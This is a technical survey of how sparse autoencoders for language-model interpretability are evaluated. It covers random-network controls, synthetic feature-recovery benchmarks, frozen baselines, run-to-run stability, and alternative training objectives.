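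Chen and colleagues set a target for how often each latent fires. In their synthetic experiments, a latent recovered a feature reliably only if it fired as often as the feature occurred, or somewhat more often. The acceptable range was narrow when many features shared few dimensions. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with target rates that range from high to low, and adjusts each latent's bias when it fires too often or hardly at all. On the data with 3 or 20 features per input, it recovered all 128 features at the stricter threshold when the targets covered a wide range, but only 3.9% when the targets were badly chosen. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so it can be reasonable even if many latents fire at the wrong rate.

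## Do high interpretability scores show that an SAE has found what the model learned?

A latent can be interpretable in two senses. It is describable if a person can say what makes it fire, and faithful if it matches something the language model learned and uses. Automated interpretability scores test only whether a latent is describable, but people who use SAEs to understand a model usually need faithful latents.

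A sparse latent can easily have a clear description without reflecting anything the model learned. Suppose a language model has random weights, so it has learned nothing. Each token still starts as its own fixed vector, and random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular to one another. A latent that points along the vector for "papers" and has a high enough threshold will fire on "papers" and almost nothing else. Its description would be short and accurate, although the model has learned nothing about papers. Sparsity makes this more likely, because the threshold that keeps L0 low also stops the latent from firing on other tokens that match it weakly.

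The same thing can happen in a trained model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but in the data the pairs always lie on a complicated curve. An SAE could learn an easily described latent for each short segment of the curve, even though the model doesn't use the curve. The post calls such latents features of the activations rather than features of the model. It argues that a method can't separate the two from one layer's activations alone.

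Its authors accept that this argument isn't conclusive. One commenter replied that knowing a model is representing a red square would be valuable even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately. That reply is reasonable if the latents reflect concepts that the model represents in some form. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so researchers can use one to check whether high scores require learned concepts.

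### SAEs trained on random transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that many interpretability methods, including SAEs, can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives.

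Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on several versions of each model:

| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | Used the model's original weights from before training |
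| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors for tokens at the input and output |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

In the noise control, the word "papers" has a different vector each time it occurs, so no latent can respond to it consistently. The control should therefore score no better than chance.

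A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones where the latent fired. In many settings, the trained and randomized models had similar scores, while the noise control was near chance. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE spliced in.

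The result held for SAEs of several widths and for k = 16. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also tried much narrower SAEs with k = 4. These reconstructed far worse than the standard ones, but their automated scores were similar despite the large change in both width and sparsity.

The overlap was weaker in small models. Randomized versions of the 70-million-parameter model had relatively low scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more structure about chess from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language may differ from chess because many concepts in text are rare and tied to particular words, so the input is already sparse in a meaningful way.

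### Latents tied to single tokens

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized models when they measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. Entropy is zero if all of a latent's activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It increased in later layers of trained models, but in randomized models it tended to be lower and didn't increase in the same way.

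In the step-0 version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, the strongest examples for one latent all contained the token "papers", and those for another contained "trainers". In a re-randomized version, a latent fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read such a description without checking the examples could think the latent was abstract.

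Entropy and the automated score were more informative together than separately. In the randomized models, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to score worse. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average score hides this difference because a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for a concept that many words can express.

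A commenter in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, similarly noted that single-token latents can get high scores most easily, since the judge only has to look for the token. The commenter also quoted the random-weights check that Bricken and colleagues had run on their one-layer model. Many latents from that random model responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone.

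Single-token latents are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores but doesn't make the scores a good test of what a model has learned. Such latents can still affect a trained model's predictions, even though similar ones can come from a random model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that removing single-token latents made their target tokens less likely in six trained language models.

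### Why random networks produce sparse activations

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that text is already a sparse combination of features, and a random network preserves this structure. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and the columns of D are feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary changes from D to WD but the code z stays the same, so an SAE trained on the output could still find a sparse code. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, for which this argument is only suggestive.

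The other explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues built data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of 5 active at once. They trained SAEs on these data and on Gaussian noise, then repeated the comparison after passing both through a small random network. Before the network, SAEs needed a much less sparse code to explain the same share of variance in the noise as in the constructed data. After the network, the difference was small.

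Heap and colleagues saw a related effect with GloVe word vectors. SAEs had a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction after the vectors had passed through a random network. A network that has learned nothing can therefore improve this tradeoff, so a good tradeoff is not evidence of learned features. They couldn't say which explanation matters more in random transformers.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

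SAEs trained on random transformers can have describable latents, so describable latents don't require learned concepts. This result doesn't tell us how many real features an SAE misses in a trained model, because nobody has a list of those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well SAEs recover features from synthetic data, where the true features are known.

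Each synthetic activation had 100 dimensions and combined an average of 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its width matched the total number of features and its sparsity matched the average number present. In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000, which is closer to the uneven frequencies researchers see in real SAEs.

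| Data | SAE | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none |
| Equal frequencies | TopK | Not stated | 99.9% |
| Unequal frequencies | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |
| Unequal frequencies | TopK | About 71% | 43% |

With equal frequencies, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which may make training less likely to find alternative dictionaries. They didn't test this explanation separately.

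When some features occurred more often than others, the SAEs mainly recovered the most common ones. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of features account for about 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The three weaker methods may therefore have had accurate latents for about half of the occurrences, and TopK for nearly all. But the methods explained about the same share of the variance, so someone comparing them by sparsity and reconstruction would not have seen TopK's advantage.

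The data have unusually many active features per dimension, which limits what we can conclude about language models. At the same ratio, Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, would have about 460 active features. BatchTopK recovered all 50 perpendicular features in the earlier experiment, so it doesn't always fail. The features here were also independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to only make recovery harder.

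They checked this with a second set of synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had built a benchmark whose features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Variance explained, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
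|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again did best. Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that the other methods matched the true features poorly despite explaining most of the variance. But at k = 20, the methods rank in the same order by reconstruction as by similarity to the true features. At k = 100, only BatchTopK and JumpReLU swap places, and they are almost tied on both measures. In these data, better reconstruction at the same L0 indicates a better dictionary, even though good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the features.

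That relationship may not hold when methods use very different encoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by greedy search, exploited the overlap between features to reconstruct better, without learning the features. They suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score if part of it never learns. They trained three baselines:

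- In the **frozen decoder** baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns freely.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder** baseline, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder again learns freely.
- In the **frozen encoder** baseline, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

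Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. These are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

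On a separate automated interpretability test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Half the sequences in that test activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.50. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and causal editing (measured by RAVEL). However, no single baseline came close on all three. The soft-frozen decoder nearly matched trained SAEs on interpretability and causal editing, while the frozen decoder nearly matched them on probing. The frozen decoder also used some information from the data, because its random directions followed the overall spread of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, it explained only 43% of the variance.

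In statistical tests by Korznikov and colleagues across methods, layers and models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than a frozen baseline on reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

Some baselines also score close to fully trained SAEs because the test barely works. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it gets full marks for leaving the other facts alone. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen JumpReLU SAE explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. These comparisons are weak evidence about what either kind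 of SAE learned.

### How much can a frozen SAE still learn?

The automated score and sparse probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have an encoder that learns freely, so the part of them that these tests measure is not random. In Chanin's audit, shuffling an SAE's decoder left its automated score unchanged, which shows more directly that the score depends on the encoder.

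In layer 12, the two fully frozen baselines did worst on the tests that depend most on their frozen part. The frozen encoder had the lower probing score, and the frozen decoder had the lower RAVEL score. This suggests the tests detect some of what training contributes. The pattern is less clear in the other layers, where all the SAEs had nearly the same RAVEL scores and the two baselines had similar probing scores.

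A frozen encoder also takes the activations of a trained language model as input. If the model places related words near one another, a random direction with a high threshold may activate on a cluster of them and get a sensible description. The cluster would reflect what the model learned, even though the SAE didn't learn to detect it. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat random SAE parts and random language models as controls for different sources of apparent interpretability.

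The soft-frozen decoder can learn a substantial part of a feature even when it can't match it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any of the decoder's random starting directions. But a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a feature perpendicular to that starting direction.

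They also tried stricter limits, which test this objection:

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Halving the largest learned component reduced the RAVEL score only slightly. That weakens the objection, but small components can add up when an edit changes many latents at once. Suppose ten equally active latents each have a component of 0.31 along the same feature and 0.95 along separate, perpendicular random directions. The feature components add to 3.1, while the perpendicular parts combine to a length of only about 3.0. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the feature, compared with 0.31 for each latent alone. This could explain why RAVEL fell much further, to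 0.554, when the decoder couldn't move at all.

If the explanation is right, the soft-frozen SAE represents learned features across groups of latents. Most people who use SAEs interpret latents one at a time, and for them it would still be a poor guide. The near-match on RAVEL would then show that an SAE can score high without faithful individual latents.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen TopK SAEs stayed competitive with trained ones, and inferred that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to language models. That inference doesn't follow, because if the tests can't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, similar scores can't show that the trained TopK dictionary was bad. Their broader conclusion is more careful, describing the work as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommending that researchers train the three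 baselines alongside any new kind of SAE. Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features.

### Do the same latents reappear?

Training several SAEs from different random starting points gives a stronger test. If the activations determine which latents an SAE should find, the same latents should appear in each one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same data from layer 7 of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original latent's. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

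When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but latents could still have high automated scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the automated score didn't reliably do.

This is somewhat surprising if latents from random models mostly represent single tokens, since every SAE could find the same tokens. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so the starting point might affect which tokens get their own latent and which share one.

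In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable latents, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect automated score. Their descriptions mentioned phrases more often and substrings less often (11%, compared with 39% for unstable latents). So the automated score gives some information about which latents in a trained model are reproducible, but it can't establish that a model has learned anything.

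Unstable latents may still reflect real structure. The unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a shared plane. SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such cases, the region may be real while the individual latents are arbitrary, even if their descriptions are good.

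TopK latents were less stable at a higher L0. Raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable latents from 62% to 50%, though it increased the variance explained from 86% to 90%. For JumpReLU, the stable share barely changed between an L0 of 29 and 93. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, at 81% with an L0 of 62, but they reconstructed worse and had been the weakest method on many SAEBench tests, so stability alone can't identify the best SAE.

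Other methods of finding features can also separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw entries of activation vectors, without an SAE. The average detection score was 0.801 for a trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for a random one, with similar gaps for Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. In the random Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75. In the random Mistral model, 11 did, which the paper attributes to similarities between input vectors that remain after passing through random layers.

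### What interventions can show

Changing a latent and watching the model's output tests more directly whether the model uses it. But latents can affect the output without being faithful. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the latents in an SAE whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed size. The trained SAE had 328. The count fell only to 225 with a random decoder and to 170 with a shuffled one. It rose to 3,040 with a random encoder, because nearly all of the latents fired on something.

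Having more latents with a causal effect therefore doesn't make an SAE better. In this experiment, the count rose because the encoder no longer kept most latents off. The same paper also reports on SAEs trained on synthetic data with 50 directions that affected the output. None of these SAEs had a latent whose cosine similarity to any of those directions reached 0.3.

An edit can also change a model's answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed how this can happen when researchers copy part of an activation from one input to another. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks whether a sentence is positive (1) or negative (−1), but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second entry, which is always zero on real text. A researcher takes a positive sentence, with activation (1, 0), and replaces its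 component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) with the component from a negative sentence, with activation (−1, 0). This component is 0.71 for the positive sentence and −0.71 for the negative one, so the edit subtracts 1 from both entries and gives (0, −1). The model's answer changes because the second entry is no longer zero.

The researcher might conclude that the model uses this direction to judge sentiment, although on ordinary text the first entry has no effect and the second never changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the opposite error is also possible, because removing a feature the model uses may change nothing if another pathway carries the same information. They regard a successful edit as moderate evidence about a model's mechanism. Stronger evidence would come from changing the input's meaning in a controlled way, checking that reconstruction error didn't cause the effect,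 and testing alternative pathways.

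## What could guide training and selection besides sparsity?

Researchers have proposed several other criteria for training SAEs or choosing between them, including the number of bits a code takes up, its effect on the model's output, the overlap between latents, and whether the same latents reappear in a second training run. Most of these proposals still limit or penalize active latents and add another criterion. Nobody has yet shown that any of them selects SAEs that people understand better.

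### Counting bits instead of latents

The lookup table described earlier has an L0 of 1 because L0 counts the latents that fire but ignores how many there were to pick from. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. Suppose someone wants to send an activation to a friend who already has the decoder. For each active latent, they have to send its value and its number in the dictionary. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, so if each value takes B bits, the total is at most about

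L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Each doubling of the width adds one bit to the description of each active latent. If each value takes 7 bits, an SAE with 1,024 latents and an L0 of 20 needs 20 × (7 + 10) = 340 bits per token. An SAE with about a million latents (2²⁰) and an L0 of 14 needs 14 × (7 + 20) = 378 bits. The second SAE is sparser but has a longer description, and it would need an L0 of 12 or less for its description to be shorter than the first's.

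This method assumes that the shortest of several equally accurate explanations is the best. But a short explanation can be unreadable, as a compressed file is, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations by adding them.

They illustrate the idea with a public SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. It needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activation entries. They estimate 13,993 bits for a lookup table with one latent for every possible 128-token text, but that figure multiplies the two bit counts in the formula instead of adding them. The correct total is about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but it is the only one of the three that loses information. The lookup table would need far more bits if the total included the dictionary, which these estimates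 leave out because its size doesn't grow with the amount of data.

Counting bits can also discourage latents for combinations of independent concepts. With an efficient code, a latent that fires on a share p of tokens takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token on average, ignoring activation strength. In Till's example, two independent features each occur on 20% of tokens. Separate latents take 1.44 bits, while latents for "1 without 2", "2 without 1" and "1 and 2" take 1.51, even though their L0 is lower (0.36 instead of 0.40). If the features occurred together on 16% of tokens and alone on 4% each, the three latents would take only 1.12 bits and would be the better choice. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose this comparison as a criterion for when to give a combination its own latent.

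Counting bits doesn't solve absorption, however. In the earlier example, concept A occurs on 30% of tokens, and concept B occurs on 10% and only with A. Separate latents take 1.35 bits per token and absorbed ones take 1.19, so counting bits favors the absorbed dictionary, as L0 does. The shortest option, at 1.16 bits, is a hierarchical code that encodes whether B is present only when A is. An ordinary SAE can't use this code because it can't represent B as a kind of A.

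### How the method chose an SAE

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They set a target reconstruction error and trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and L0 values that all reached it. They then rounded the latent values as coarsely as the error allowed, which left about 5 bits per value, and picked the SAE with the shortest description.

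Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description had an intermediate width and L0, and learned pen strokes that several digits share. Choosing the lowest L0 at the same error would have selected an SAE that learned near-copies of whole digits.

The main practical objection is that the method can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. It doesn't specify how many extra bits a given reduction in error justifies, so it can't rank an SAE with an L0 of 10 against one with an L0 of 100 and a lower error. Researchers have to train a set of SAEs to the same error, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. They also have to choose that error, and a different choice could lead to a different SAE. The evidence is limited too, because Ayonrinde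 and colleagues judged the digit features by eye and didn't use the method to select an SAE for a language model.

### Training for the model's output

Squared error gives equal weight to every part of an activation, including parts that later layers ignore. An SAE can therefore spend latents on patterns in the data that make no difference to what the model does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train SAEs on the model's output instead. They splice the SAE into the frozen language model and minimize

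loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where y is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, ŷ is its distribution with the SAE spliced in, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The assumption is that a direction matters to the extent that it affects the model's predictions. This replaces reconstruction as the goal, but the L1 penalty remains.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that did similar damage to its predictions:

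| Training goal | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on the output needed the fewest active latents, but activations in later layers differed substantially from normal, so the model may have reached the same predictions in a different way. SAEs trained this way from different random starting points also learned quite different latents. Adding a term to the training loss for reconstruction error in later layers largely fixed both problems. Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

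Braun and colleagues used a language model to score the interpretability of about 200 latents per SAE. At a similar L0, SAEs trained to reproduce the model's output and later-layer activations scored no differently from ordinary ones. Among SAEs that degraded the model's predictions by a similar amount, those trained this way scored higher in two of three layers. But they also had about half the L0, and automated scores often rise as L0 falls, so the advantage may come from sparsity rather than the new objective.

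### Budgets that vary with the input

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, but someone still has to choose the average. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to work out from the activation itself how many latents should be active.

Top-AFA relies on Pythagoras's theorem. If the active latents have perpendicular directions of length one, the squares of their values add up to the square of the activation's length. Top-AFA therefore adds latents, strongest first, until the sum of their squares reaches that total. For an activation of length 5 and latent values of 4, 3, 1 and 1, it keeps two latents, because 4² + 3² = 5². If the values are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1, it keeps four.

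This method avoids choosing k by assuming that directions are almost perpendicular. If the first two directions in the example had a cosine similarity of 0.5, latents with values of 4 and 3 would add up to a vector of length 6.1 instead of 5. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on this error, but it is too loose for real SAEs. For their GPT-2 SAEs, which have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, the proof gives an upper limit on the code's length only if no two directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.00008, but with that many directions the largest can't be below 0.035. The approximation could still work well on average, since positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

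Top-AFA reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK in two of the three GPT-2 layers that Lee and colleagues focused on. It needed an extra loss term to do this, one that pulls the two lengths together, and when they changed that term's weight from 1/32, Top-AFA did worse than TopK. A researcher who uses Top-AFA no longer has to tune k but may have to tune this weight. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the latents were interpretable.

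In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) instead assume that complex text needs more latents. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activation on the last token. The prediction sets k to a value between 20 and 320, and the loss also includes a small L1 penalty. They reported better reconstruction than seven other kinds of SAE at the same sparsity. They also present the rise in k with complexity as support for the method, but the method is designed to raise k with predicted complexity.

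The evidence that AdaptiveK's latents are easier to understand is mainly a few examples. On a biomedical passage, its latents fired on technical terms such as "resonance spectroscopy", while those of a TopK SAE also fired on words such as "been" and "groups". The main SAEs were trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 texts, compared with the 500 million tokens used for SAEBench. A judge's idea of complexity may also not match the number of features in an activation, since even a simple sentence has a language, a tone and a grammatical structure.

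*SoftSAE* (2026) needs no judge because it learns the number of latents for each input together with the rest of the SAE. This number rises with the complexity of the text or image. SoftSAE's tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction is competitive with strong alternatives, though training takes more compute. Its results are better evidence than AdaptiveK's that complex inputs need more latents, because the relationship isn't built into SoftSAE.

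### Penalizing directions that overlap

In the absorption example, the two absorbed latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, whereas faithful latents for A and B would have a similarity of 0. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty on overlapping decoder directions to a BatchTopK SAE. The penalty is the square of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, averaged over all latents. To save computation, training splits the latents into random groups at each step and compares them only within a group. The penalty does not apply to two latents that point in opposite directions, which is useful if they represent the two sides of a quantity such as sentence position.

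On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65%. It explained slightly less of the variance than BatchTopK but about 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs. Tests with meta-SAEs gave 15% less evidence that latents were combinations of others. Part of that drop follows directly from making the latents' directions closer to perpendicular, which leaves them with less in common for a meta-SAE to detect. OrtSAE's score on spurious correlation removal rose by 6%, but Chanin's audit found that test unreliable. Its automated interpretability scores were only comparable with those of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

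The penalty assumes that a model's features are nearly perpendicular, which may be wrong for related concepts. If a language model represents lions and tigers with similar directions, the penalty pushes their latents apart and makes both less accurate. Several later methods weaken the assumption:

- *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) expects directions at different levels of a hierarchy to be perpendicular but lets directions at the same level overlap. "Lion" and "tiger" could then be similar to each other.
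- *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalizes a latent when the meta-SAE can rebuild its direction from a few shared components.
- *C²R* makes its penalty on similar latents depend on how strongly they fire, to avoid destroying rare features. Adding it to OrtSAE improved the results further.

Perpendicular decoder directions are also useful for editing activations, whatever the model's own features look like. If two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 1 along the first also moves the activation by 0.5 along the second. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds an overlap penalty to a TopK SAE so that researchers can edit one latent without disturbing others. But interference between latents doesn't depend only on decoder angles. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that an encoder can also offset it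 by adjusting its biases or the lengths and angles of its own directions.

### Using the order of the text

An SAE's loss sums a separate term for each token, so it doesn't reward giving neighboring tokens related codes. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that concepts are independent across tokens and that the number of concepts needed doesn't depend on a token's position. Neither assumption fits language well. In two language models, they found that activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, and that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation.

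Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts as much as it can from earlier tokens, and a TopK or BatchTopK encoder represents what is left. Only the second part has to be sparse. This could help with the weather objection, because temperature and humidity stay relevant throughout a weather report and the first part can represent them without being sparse. On web text, the method's reconstruction error matched that of a BatchTopK SAE.

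Lubana and colleagues then tested whether the predictable part tracks the structure of a text. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. They also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb but at first looks like a noun. Clustering the predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while clustering the SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one.

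Some of this smoothness comes from the method's design, because the predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens. An editing experiment gives more independent evidence. The model processed a long random walk over a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and learned which words could follow which. Replacing the final token's code with the code for another node changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine nodes. The same replacement with SAE codes didn't have the expected effect for any node.

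In a deeper layer of Llama, the sparse part, rather than the dense part, accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind ordinary SAEs may suit deeper layers. They give examples of readable latents from the sparse part but don't systematically compare interpretability. The dense part has no limit on L0, so people have to study it through similarity maps and plots instead of reading a short list of latents.

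### Do two training runs agree?

Agreement between training runs distinguished a trained model from a random one in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, and it could also help researchers choose between finished SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) took two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and paired their latents one to one to maximize the average similarity. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

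By this measure, two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M SAEs with about 33,000 latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. As in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, TopK SAEs agreed less at higher k, and SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Agreement also fell with width and rose with longer training.

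*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency and measure it routinely. Its measure averages the similarity between matched latents, and it reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This figure is not directly comparable to the 30% because the two measures are different. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. On synthetic data, the paper's measure tracked how well SAEs recovered the true features. On real activations, latents that matched more closely also had more similar descriptions.

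Two SAEs can show low agreement even when they have found the same things. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) considers a case where one SAE has a single latent and another has several with the same decoder direction, each covering different inputs. Both SAEs add the same vector to every reconstruction, but one-to-one matching pairs the single latent with only one of the several and leaves the rest unmatched.

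SAEs from different runs can also agree closely without having meaningful latents. Principal component analysis normally gives the same directions, apart from their signs, each time it is run on the same data, but Cunningham and colleagues found those directions much harder to describe than SAE latents in early layers. Training also favors absorbing general concepts into specific latents in every run, so a distorted latent can reappear reliably. A shared random seed can produce agreement too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE began from the same seed, which may explain some of the matches other researchers had found between SAEs for neighboring layers.

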